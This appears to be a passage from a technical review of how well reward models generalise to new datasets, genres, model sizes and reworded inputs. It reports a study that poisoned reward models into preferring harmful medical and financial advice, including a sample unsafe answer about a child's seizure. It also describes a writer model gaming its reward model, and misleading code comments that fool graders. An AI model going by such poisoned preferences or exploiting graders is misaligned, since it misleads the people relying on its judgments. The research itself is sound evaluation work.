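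Le and colleagues suspect that training shifts a model's internal features towards peculiarities of the source dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal activations move away from those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised the lead over the teacher on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 8.19 points. Across all transfers, it reduced the average gap to a model trained on the target's gold labels from 6.37 to 5.45 points. Stopping training early gave part of the same benefit. But the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 remained 2.6 points behind its teacher on Anthropic Helpful at the best setting. The results are consistent with the idea that drifting features harm transfer, but Le and colleagues acknowledge that they don't rule out other causes.

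The datasets differ in too many ways for this experiment to isolate a cause. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred responses average 389 and 56. People compared the responses in both datasets, but HelpSteer3 recorded graded preferences from several annotators. UltraFeedback's preferences came from ratings by GPT-4. Le and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the effects of prompts, response styles, annotators and labelling policies.

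Some cues hardly change between helpfulness datasets. The preferred response is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in every helpfulness dataset, but in only 34% to 43% in the harmlessness datasets. A model that learned to favour longer responses from one helpfulness dataset could use the same weak cue in the other two. The cue would lower its accuracy only if it were trained on one category and tested on the other, which Le and colleagues did not try.

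### Higher scores on an unfamiliar test

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba report a much more favourable result in *Writing-Zero*. They trained a generative reward model to compare pieces of Chinese writing, starting from the language model Qwen3-32B-Base. They then tested it on RewardBench, a mostly unrelated English benchmark of about 3,000 comparisons in chat, reasoning and safety. It scored 87.4%, which they present as strong generalisation beyond its training. On their own two tests of Chinese writing, it scored 57.5% and 54.8%.

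| Reward model or judge | Cultural and creative writing | Everyday writing | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise writing model | 57.5 | 54.8 | 87.4 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 53.0 | 46.8 | 84.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.4 | 56.3 | 94.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 56.6 | 54.0 | 95.1 |
| In-house scalar model | 64.7 | 62.8 | 92.9 |

Every model in the comparison scored 28 to 41 points higher on RewardBench than on the writing tests, including Claude-3.5-Sonnet, a general language model that Jia and colleagues used as a judge without training it on their pairs. The simplest explanation is that RewardBench is easier, or at least that its labels depend less on taste. There may be no definite answer to which of two competent essays is better, as there is for a RewardBench pair in which one solution to a mathematics problem is wrong.

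The base model's existing ability probably matters too. A language model with 32 billion parameters has already learned a good deal about mathematics, code and unsafe requests before it is trained on preference pairs. Training on Chinese writing may have taught it little more than to compare two responses and report scores in the right format. The comparison does not include Qwen3-32B-Base before preference training, so it cannot show how much the writing pairs contributed to the 87.4%. Li and colleagues did test PersRM-R1's base model.

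General preferences also influenced the writing model indirectly. Jia and colleagues began with 30,000 writing pairs and kept the roughly 10,000 in which their scalar model scored the preferred response high and well above the other. They had trained that model on 200,000 pairs, most of them not about writing. As with Li and colleagues' filtering, this selection may have left mostly the easier pairs.

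The scalar model scored higher than the pairwise model on both writing tests and on RewardBench, but it gave worse results when Jia and colleagues used it to train a writer from the same base model. Early in training, some of the writer's responses turned into gibberish. The writer also learned to append explanations of how well its text met the request, and these were about seven times as long as those of the writer trained with the pairwise model. The two writers were trained with different algorithms, so the reward models may not be solely responsible for the difference. Still, accuracy on fixed pairs, whether or not they resembled the training data, did not show how easily a writer could exploit the reward model.

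### From Reddit stories to machine-written ones

Reward models for creative writing can also show the opposite pattern, with good accuracy on the original kind of text and a weaker result on a new kind. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired short stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs from before 2023 and tested them on 2,480 later pairs. The best models reached 78% accuracy, compared with 73% for the strongest general language model, Claude-3.7-Sonnet.

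Longer stories had won 65% of the time, so Fein and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This removed length as one obvious shortcut. A small reward model they trained without this step strongly favoured the longer story, and its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70% even though it had far more training pairs.

They then tested the reward model on stories from outside Reddit. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Forty-six people in the United States and Britain compared the stories that the reward model ranked highest and lowest for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The judges chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked story 41% of the time, or 58% to 42% excluding the remaining answers.

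The 57% is not directly comparable with the 78%, because an upvote count combines the votes of many readers, while the 57% counts the choices of individuals. If 11 people each had a 58% chance of choosing the story the model scored higher, independently of one another, a majority would choose it in about 71% of pairs. However, these pairs consisted of the stories the model scored best and worst out of 64, and its scores would presumably match people's choices less often for stories that it scored more closely.

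Some of what the model learned from Reddit carried over to the machine-written stories. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, which came within 5 points of the model on the Reddit pairs, did no better than chance on the machine-written pairs. But the machine-written pairs were also judged by paid judges instead of Reddit users, and by direct choices instead of upvotes, so the weaker agreement cannot be attributed to the stories alone.

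### A preference for harmful advice

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found striking transfer between subjects when they deliberately trained reward models to go wrong. They took two strong scalar reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, and trained each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the harmful response labelled as preferred. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The harmful response says there is usually no need to rush to hospital, and the sound one says a doctor must see the child that day.

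They tested the models on 799 pairs covering eight subjects, including law, sport, careers and home safety. Before the extra training, neither model preferred the harmful response in any pair. Afterwards, the Llama model trained on medicine preferred it in 86.0% of pairs from the other seven subjects, and the one trained on finance did so in 97.3%. (A summary line in the paper gives 94.9% for finance, but the seven results it summarises average 97.3%.) The Qwen models reached about 90% and 95%.

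The models had learned something that did not depend on subject. It was not the style of one text generator either, since DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the test pairs. Puri and Prakash also matched the training responses for length and cautious wording. They made the harmful answer urge a dangerous action in about half the pairs and discourage a necessary one in the rest, so a rule such as "prefer the answer that recommends doing nothing" would not have worked.

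Puri and Prakash conclude that the models learned something narrower than a general preference for harmful responses, although such a preference would also explain the earlier results. On pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions, such as which historical figures to invite to dinner or what to do about an unhappy marriage, the Llama models preferred the harmful answer in only 16.9% of cases after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. After financial training, the share ranged from 90% on a question about a husband to 3% on historical figures. On the safety section of RewardBench 2, the same models' accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.3% and 89.8%, whereas a model that generally preferred harmful responses would have been wrong most of the time. Puri and Prakash's training and test pairs all contain plausible but bad advice to someone with an everyday problem, and the rule the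 models learned seems to apply mainly to that kind of exchange.

In a control experiment, Puri and Prakash trained another Llama model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the preferred one was more polite. The model then preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the 799 test pairs. The more polite answers were also vaguer and more reassuring, and the harmful answers were likewise more reassuring than the sound ones. Part of the rule that carried over from medicine to the other subjects may therefore be a preference for reassurance, though 9.5% is far too low to account for the 86%.

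The reversal was also easier because the original models already separated sound advice from harmful advice perfectly, so the new pairs only had to change which kind scored higher. Training on politeness cut the Llama model's average reward lead for sound advice from 37 points to 3. Training on the harmful pairs moved the average just past zero, to a lead of 2.6 or 3.6 points for the harmful response. Pairwise accuracy counts only which response scores higher, so this small shift past zero appears as an almost complete change of preference.

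This experiment complicates the question of topic overfitting because it shows that a reward model can learn a rule from one subject, apply it to seven others with more than 85% accuracy, and still not have learned the rule that the labels seem to express. If Puri and Prakash had tested only their eight subjects, the model would have seemed to have learned the principle "prefer harm".

### What a move between datasets can identify

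A successful transfer is most informative when researchers know how well simple cues, such as length, work on the new data. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels scored 73.5% on UltraFeedback. Always choosing the longer response there would score about 56%, so length alone cannot explain the result. Researchers can make the same comparison for any cue they have measured, but it cannot rule out an unmeasured cue or several weak cues combined.

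Failure on a second dataset is harder to interpret than success, as it is with a new genre, because the two datasets' judges may have different preferences. This is less of a problem for personal reward models. In Li and colleagues' task, the right response is the one that matches the exemplar's author, and that criterion could stay the same for any texts with known authors.

CROSSNEWS, which contains articles and tweets by the same journalists, could easily be used for a transfer test of PersRM-R1. The model would receive an article as the exemplar and choose between a tweet by the same journalist and a tweet by another. Both tweets would be human writing, and neither would be a near-copy of the article. The test would also have to be run on Li and colleagues' base model, to show how much of the score came from their training. If PersRM-R1 kept most of its 20-point lead over the base model,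 the lead could not be explained by rejecting machine prose or recognizing copied wording. It could still be explained by topic matching, unless the two journalists wrote about the same subject.

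## Why small models do worse on unseen domains

Li and colleagues describe the unseen-genre test as challenging, "especially for RMs with relatively small size". Small models could be less accurate in every genre, which would suggest only that they are weaker judges. They could also lose more accuracy than large models when the genre changes, which would suggest that they rely more on patterns tied to their training data.

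### Model size in the PersRM-R1 test

Li and colleagues tested two families of general language models at several sizes, along with a Mistral model, three scalar reward models and their own PersRM-R1. Accuracies are percentages:

| Model | Emails and essays | Unseen genres | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 72.4 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.8 | 83.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.1 | 86.7 | −0.4 |
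| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 73.8 | −5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.3 | 93.7 | −0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.2 | 74.8 | −1.4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (scalar) | 69.2 | 64.3 | −4.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (scalar) | 68.1 | 62.8 | −5.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 68.4 | 68.8 | +0.4 |
| PersRM-R1-3B | 92.2 | 89.7 | −2.5 |
| PersRM-R1-7B | 94.6 | 92.3 | −2.3 |

The smallest Qwen and Llama models lost more accuracy on the unseen genres than the larger ones, but most of the gap between them was already there on emails and essays. Llama-3.1-8B trailed the 70-billion-parameter version by 15.0 points on emails and essays and by 19.9 on the unseen genres, so about three quarters of the gap did not come from the change of genre. For Qwen's 7B and 32B models, the share was about four fifths.

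Size also poorly predicts how much accuracy a model loses on unseen domains. Accuracy changes among the outside models with 7 or 8 billion parameters spanned 7 points, more than the difference between the small and large versions of either family.

The outside models did not train on these pairs, so they could not have overfit to them. Blogs, interviews and chats may simply be harder for a weak judge. The two versions of PersRM-R1 give a fairer test because they trained on the same pairs. The 3B version trailed the 7B version by 2.4 points on emails and essays and by 2.6 on the unseen genres. The extra 0.2 points is about one pair out of 439, so nearly all of the smaller model's deficit was already present on emails and essays. However, comparing two models so close in size cannot rule out a larger effect across a wider range of sizes.

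Two extra exemplars raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 3.4 points on emails and essays and by 3.8 on the unseen genres, so its drop from the first group to the second hardly changed. Llama-3.1-70B gained at most 0.3 points, which suggests that the smaller model gets less from a single exemplar.

### Accuracy on the line

Comparing losses in percentage points is misleading when models start from different levels. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, offer a better comparison. They trained a wide range of image classifiers and tested each on familiar data and on shifted data, such as satellite photos from later years. For most shifts, accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on shifted data almost exactly. The relation was close to a straight line on a probit scale:

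$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}}),$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The scale turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so a percentage point counts for more near 100%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models and 98.4% among 162 satellite-photo models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but left the line itself unchanged.

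A small model on such a line does worse on new data, but only as much as its accuracy on familiar data predicts. It can still lose more percentage points than a large model. For example, if a new genre lowers every model's accuracy by 0.1 on the probit scale, a model at 75.8% falls to 72.6%, a loss of 3.2 points, while a model at 94.3% falls to 93.1%, a loss of 1.2 points.

In 2020, Taori and colleagues introduced the term effective robustness for the difference between a model's accuracy on shifted data and the accuracy that the line predicts:

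$$\text{effective robustness} = a_{\text{new}} - \Phi\big(\alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}})\big).$$

A line fitted to the six general language models in the table has $\alpha \approx -0.13$ and $\beta \approx 1.07$. It predicts 73.1% for Qwen2.5-7B on the unseen genres, so the model's starting accuracy accounts for 2.7 of the 3.4 points it lost. Llama-3.1-8B scores 3.3 points below its predicted 77.1%, while Mistral-7B scores 1.2 points above its predicted accuracy. The small models therefore show no consistent loss beyond what the line predicts.

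The line predicts 91.7% for PersRM-R1-3B and 94.3% for PersRM-R1-7B. Both models score 2.0 points lower than predicted. Adding the five other outside models to the fit raises the shortfall to 2.5 points for both. Training thus seems to have helped slightly more in the genres it covered than in new ones, and equally at both sizes.

This estimate is rough because it uses only six models, Llama-3.1-70B strongly influences the slope, and 2 points on the unseen genres represent only about nine pairs. Miller and colleagues' lines also mostly describe models trained on the familiar data, whereas these six language models had not trained on any of Li and colleagues' pairs.

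Effective robustness also cannot show which rule a model follows, because a model that matches topics could look just as robust here as one that has learned a preference principle.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the pattern. In tumour detection from tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new one. On wildlife photos, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Reward models start from pretrained language models with different training histories, so they may not share a line.

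Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that when training data are noisy and contain irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on shifted data. Shortcuts can have the same effect when models rely on them over the more complex features that determine the right answer. This is a concern for reward models because people disagree about preferences and the data often contain shortcuts.

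The transfer experiments by Le and colleagues include one such reversal. After training on HelpSteer3, Qwen3-8B scored 79.2% on that dataset and Qwen3-1.7B scored 75.7%. On Anthropic Helpful, Qwen3-8B scored 58.4% and Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.4%.

### Larger gaps between datasets

That reversal was unusual. Le and colleagues trained small and large models on gold labels from each dataset, so comparing their accuracies shows the effect of size without errors from a weak teacher's labels. The gaps between sizes were widest for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. The 8B model beat the 1B model by 5.3 points on HelpSteer3, 9.6 on UltraFeedback and 8.0 on Anthropic Helpful, where the 1B model was barely better than guessing.

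The table gives the 8B models' average lead over the small ones, in percentage points:

| Models and type of preference | Same dataset as training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B over 1B, helpfulness | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama, 8B over 1B, harmlessness | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, 8B over 1.7B, helpfulness | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen, 8B over 1.7B, harmlessness | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Average | 2.2 | 3.6 |

These results support Li and colleagues' claim better than their own test does. Each dataset counts equally in both columns, so differences in difficulty between datasets cannot explain why the average gap is wider on other datasets. The small models' lower starting accuracy cannot explain it either, because the larger models' average lead also grows on the probit scale, from 0.085 to 0.133. But about 60% of the small models' deficit on other datasets was already present on the dataset they trained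 on.

A new dataset changes much more than the genre, and the gap between 8 billion and 1 billion parameters is wider than the gap between 7 billion and 3 billion. The extra drop in accuracy may therefore appear only when the model is very small or the change is very large.

### When larger models do no better

In Personalized RewardBench, where the preferred response meets one user's particular criteria, larger models often have no advantage. These are averages of the accuracies that Ma and colleagues report for three subject areas, in percent:

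| Model family and sizes | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2: 1.8B, 7B, 20B | 54.4 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2: 1B, 3B, 8B | 66.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| R3: 4B, 8B, 14B | 65.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| mR3: 4B, 8B, 14B | 65.7 | 66.0 | 63.8 |

InternLM2's 20B model trailed its 7B model in all three areas, including by 7.8 points on society and culture. Ma and colleagues conclude that personal preferences require specialised training rather than more parameters. However, a larger model might make better use of a user's profile, which the models in this comparison did not receive. The benchmark also has no matching test on familiar data, so it measures the models' accuracy but not how much that accuracy drops on a new domain.

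Strong models also lose accuracy on new material. *RewardBench 2* reports that leading models score at least 20 points lower on its mostly unseen prompts than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format, which has four candidate responses instead of two. If a model ranks the right response above any one rival 90% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it will rank that response first among four only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time. The format change could therefore lower accuracy by 17 points on its own.

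### Knowledge and surface cues

Researchers have compared models of different sizes to study the effects of surface cues and additional preference data. The evidence on base knowledge and explicit reasoning is less direct.

In the largest experiment, reported in *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes as preferred, and measured the models' loss on 12 outside test sets.

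Six of these sets cover subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code and science. More training pairs did not help the 1.5B model on any of them. The 7B model improved slightly on two but got worse on some harder ones, while the 72B model improved on all six. Because all three models had the same training pairs, a shortage of preference data cannot explain the differences. Weaker base knowledge is a plausible explanation, since a model that cannot solve a problem will struggle to tell which solution is right. But a larger model also has more capacity to learn from the pairs, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

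Knowledge probably matters less for recognising a writer's style. On the three test sets based on subjective preferences, the 7B and 72B models performed about equally well, and the 1.5B model did worse. More training pairs did not reduce the loss at any model size.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that style made the larger model's advantage look smaller than it was. They measured how strongly each model's choices correlated with response length and with formatting such as lists and headings. The correlation tended to fall as model size and training data increased, though it stayed higher than for people's own choices. Early in training, the models ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer but only 57% when it was shorter. The second figure rose slowly as training continued.

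When Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted the three subjective tests for length and formatting, the 72B model outperformed the 7B model on two of them. Small models therefore rely more on these surface cues, which could hurt them wherever the cues no longer predict which response is preferred. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred response is longer or shorter, so it is unknown whether this reliance explains the losses in their test.

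### More preference data

Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested whether additional data could make up for size. They fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 human comparisons, with and without the StackExchange training beforehand. Accuracies are percentages, adjusted for length and formatting:

| Test | 7B | 7B, StackExchange first | 72B | 72B, StackExchange first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
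| RewardBench reasoning | 88.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Polished but flawed answers (OffsetBias) | 78.9 | 86.6 | 83.1 | 89.8 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 66.5 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 58.8 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| People's choices in Chatbot Arena | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |

On RewardBench reasoning, the additional data brought the 7B model almost level with a 72B model trained without it. On flawed answers, the 7B model overtook that 72B model. A shortage of preference data therefore explains part of the small model's deficit on these tests, but much less of its deficit on broad knowledge. There, the same data raised the 7B model's score by 3 points and the 72B model's by almost 5, so the gap widened.

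The additional training data need not resemble the test data. In an earlier comparison, Wang, Lin and colleagues trained one 7B model on 800,000 pairs from all of StackExchange and another on pairs from only its mathematics site. The first model agreed with people's choices in Chatbot Arena 62.8% of the time, and the second 62.9%. A 7B model can thus apply preferences learned from one subject to many others, although neither result is far above the 50% expected from guessing.

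Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, worked with much smaller models. They fill in a blank with the number of the better response, and Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety as well as one model for all three. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, in percent:

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 150 million parameters each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
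| Three specialists, 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| One model for all three areas, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| OpenAssistant's reward model, 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

The 400-million-parameter specialist matched a model 175 times its size on reasoning but trailed it by 10.9 points on chat. Pan suggests that earlier training on conversations gave the larger model an advantage. Similar training raised the small model's chat accuracy to 83.9%, closing almost half the gap. OpenAssistant's model, also with 400 million parameters, had fair accuracy on chat but did worse than chance on reasoning. Where a small model is weak therefore seems to depend heavily on its training.

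Size may still limit how many areas one model can cover. In Pan's comparison, the single 400M model scored lower overall than the three 150M specialists, and averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good general model either. But Pan tested the specialists in areas covered by their training data, so these are not results on unseen domains. The specialists also received both responses at once, while RewardBench normally has a model score each response separately.

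### Reasoning before scoring

Explicit reasoning might help small models, since RM-R1-7B and RRM-7B kept their accuracy on Li and colleagues' unseen genres. RM-R1-7B outscored Qwen2.5-32B on both sets of genres, so 7 billion parameters are enough for the task. But RM-R1 and RRM had also trained on other judging tasks, so reasoning may not fully explain their results.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, compared the effects of reasoning and model size more directly. They trained models to choose the better of two story continuations and tested them on 500 pairs judged by professional screenwriters. The reasoning models scored 64.5% at 7B, 66.7% at 14B and 68.3% at 32B. Scalar models built on the same language models scored 51.8%, 53.2% and 54.1%. The smallest reasoning model beat the largest scalar model by more than 10 points. Going from 7B to 32B added less than 4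 points for either kind. However, the reasoning models also learned from explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the test included no change of domain.

After the supervised stage alone, the 7B PersRM-R1 model wrote out its reasoning before scoring, but its accuracy still fell more on the unseen genres than its base model's did. Li and colleagues did not train a scalar model on the same pairs. Training one at both 3B and 7B would show whether reasoning narrows the gap between small and large models in a new genre.

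## Tests that change one thing at a time

A reward model that has learned why someone prefers a text should make the same choice when only the wording changes, and a different choice when the person's wishes change. A new genre or dataset tests neither well because it changes several things at once. Some recent experiments change one factor and hold the rest of the text pair fixed.

### New wording and new domains

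Razin and colleagues compared two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model is the ordinary scalar kind, with a linear layer on top of the model's internal representation. An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained language model gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. A response whose probability has doubled therefore scores $\beta \ln 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train language models on preference pairs, produces an implicit reward model as a by-product. Both kinds can learn from the same pairs with the same loss.

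In a small controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed. After training on 80 statements, both kinds of model ranked every pair correctly on 40 new statements. The researchers then changed only the phrasing of the responses, so that agreement became "My response would be absolutely" and disagreement became "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing. Testing only on new statements would not have shown this difference.

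Razin and colleagues trace the failure to the effect of a single training step on a new response. If the internal representations stay fixed, the step changes an explicit model's score in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_c - h_r),$$

where $h_{\text{new}}$, $h_c$ and $h_r$ represent the new response, the chosen one and the rejected one, each together with its prompt. A paraphrase of the chosen response usually has a similar representation, so its score rises too. An implicit model's score also depends on the exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so training that makes "yes" more likely can make "absolutely" less likely.

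For a more realistic test, they trained both kinds on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated both responses in each test pair. The table gives average accuracies in percent, on 200 pairs per test:

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unchanged | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
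| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models lead by an average of 6.3 points on the three reworded tests, but the implicit models lead by 9.9 points on the new domains. Anyone who chose between them by accuracy on unseen domains would pick the implicit models, which do worse on new wording.

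The table is weaker evidence that new wording harms implicit models more than explicit ones. Paraphrasing lowered both kinds' scores by between 6 and 7 points, while translation lowered the explicit models' scores by about 10 points and the implicit models' by only about 3. Razin and colleagues argue that the unchanged test is already partly a test of new wording, because its responses express familiar kinds of content in different words. That would explain why the implicit models start 10.6 points behind, but they could also be worse at judging chat in general.

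A second experiment avoids this problem because both kinds of model start with equal accuracy. After training on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics pairs, each scored 97% on held-out pairs from the same set. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which Razin and colleagues treat as the same domain in different wording, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. On code, the implicit models did better, scoring 74.0% against 60.4% for the explicit ones.

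They also tested a simple generative design, which asks the language model whether a response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It handled the paraphrased statements perfectly, and after training on UltraFeedback it averaged 66.6% on the reworded tests, about the same as the explicit models. PersRM-R1 is also generative, but the design tested here did not reason in writing before scoring.

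### Edits that should not change the ranking

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, while the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer" (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025, *reWordBench*). Some of the 47-point gap between explicit and implicit models in the second experiment may therefore come from how the models respond to these formats.

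Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on RewardBench pairs after 28 kinds of edit. Most of the edits treat both responses alike, so the better response should still win even if the edit makes both a little worse. Here are the results for two scalar models and one generative model, with accuracy before and after each edit in percent:

| Edit | Skywork-Reward 8B (scalar) | InternLM2 20B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) |
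|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| One word deleted | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by look-alike characters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" added to good code, "# good" to bad code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

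Swapping the formats is the most useful of these tests because it targets a known shortcut without changing the mathematics. The 8B Skywork model lost 22 points, so it had clearly been relying on the boxed answer format. InternLM2 lost nothing, though the two models had done equally well on the original pairs. Adding misleading comments is a harsher test because it gives the model false evidence about the code as well as changing how the code looks.

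The paraphrase results are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to write the paraphrases and checked only a small number by hand. If a paraphrase blurred the flaw that made one response worse, that would explain part of any fall in accuracy. Razin and colleagues checked their paraphrases more closely. They read 40 by hand and found that 39 kept the meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of the full 400 as doubtful.

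The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. With $s$ for the score in the training data, the loss for each response is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. On ordinary chat pairs, this model scored 90.5%, against 93.6% for one with standard training. On the edited pairs it scored 82.6% against 78.3%. It had trained only on paraphrases, yet its average loss from the other edits was also about half as large. A developer who looked only at the original test would have rejected the sturdier model.

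The same training would be a mistake for personal style, because a paraphrase usually removes the writer's habits. The reward model's choice should instead stay the same when an edit keeps those habits and changes something else, such as the subject.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applies the idea to reward models that judge robots. Its benchmark keeps the robot's movements fixed and rewords the instruction by substituting words, rearranging the sentence or describing the goal instead of the action. Two models trained to reward robots were more stable than general-purpose ones. Some models were accurate on average, but their judgments changed when the instruction was reworded, while others were stable but consistently wrong.

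### The same task with a different style wanted

A reward model that ignored the prompt would give a response the same score even when the prompt changed, so researchers also need tests in which the right answer changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the task fixed and varies the style the user wants.

The benchmark has 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, drawn from 3,371 candidate prompts. For each task, language models wrote four responses with different style profiles. A profile sets formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure each to one of five levels, and any two profiles for a task differ by at least eight levels in total. Another model then read all four responses and wrote a request to suit each one. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", the terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual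 one suits a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per task.

Each of the four responses is right for one request and wrong for the other three, so a rule that uses only the responses does no better than chance. Suppose a model always scores the longer response higher. For any two responses, the first is right for one request and the second is right for another, but the model picks the same response both times. Its pairwise accuracy is exactly 50%, however strongly length predicted the label in its training data, and it picks the best of the four responses for only 25% of requests. In the PersRM-R1 test, by contrast, machine-written responses are always the wrong ones.

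Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best, a scalar model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, averaged 70.0% pairwise accuracy over the four areas. The older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which Li and colleagues also tested, scored 64.7%. Explicit models again did better than implicit ones where style decides the answer. Of two versions of Tülu 3 with the same 8-billion-parameter base, the explicit reward model scored 62.7% and the DPO model 55.4%.

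These scores show that reward models can adjust to a stated preference, but not reliably. They do not show whether a model can infer a preference from a person's writing, because each request in RMGAP describes the reader or the purpose outright. The model that wrote each request was given the response it was meant to suit and may have reused its words, so a reward model could still improve its score by matching words. All the responses are machine-written, and Zhou and Li acknowledge that results on human writing might differ.

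### Picking one response out of four

On the chat tasks, the best scalar model had a pairwise accuracy of 73.1%, but it ranked the right response first among all four only 56.1% of the time. The second measure is stricter because the model fails if any other response scores higher than the right one, while pairwise accuracy still gives credit for each response that scores lower.

Let $b$ be the share of requests for which the right response beats all three rivals, and $w$ the average share of rivals that it beats in the remaining requests. Pairwise accuracy is then

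$$P = b + (1-b)\,w.$$

With $P = 0.731$ and $b = 0.561$, $w$ is about 0.39. When the model failed, the right response still beat 1.2 of its three rivals on average, which raised the pairwise score.

In a failed case, the correct response can still beat up to two of the three others, so a pairwise accuracy of 73.1% could accompany any best-of-four accuracy from 19.3% to 73.1%. If the three comparisons were independent, best-of-four accuracy would be $0.731^3 \approx 39\%$. The model did better than that because its errors were concentrated in certain requests. The gap between pairwise and best-of-four accuracy was wider in writing (67.7% and 45.2%) and reasoning (65.9% and 42.0%).

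Best-of-four accuracy is closer to what developers need when they use a reward model to choose among several responses.

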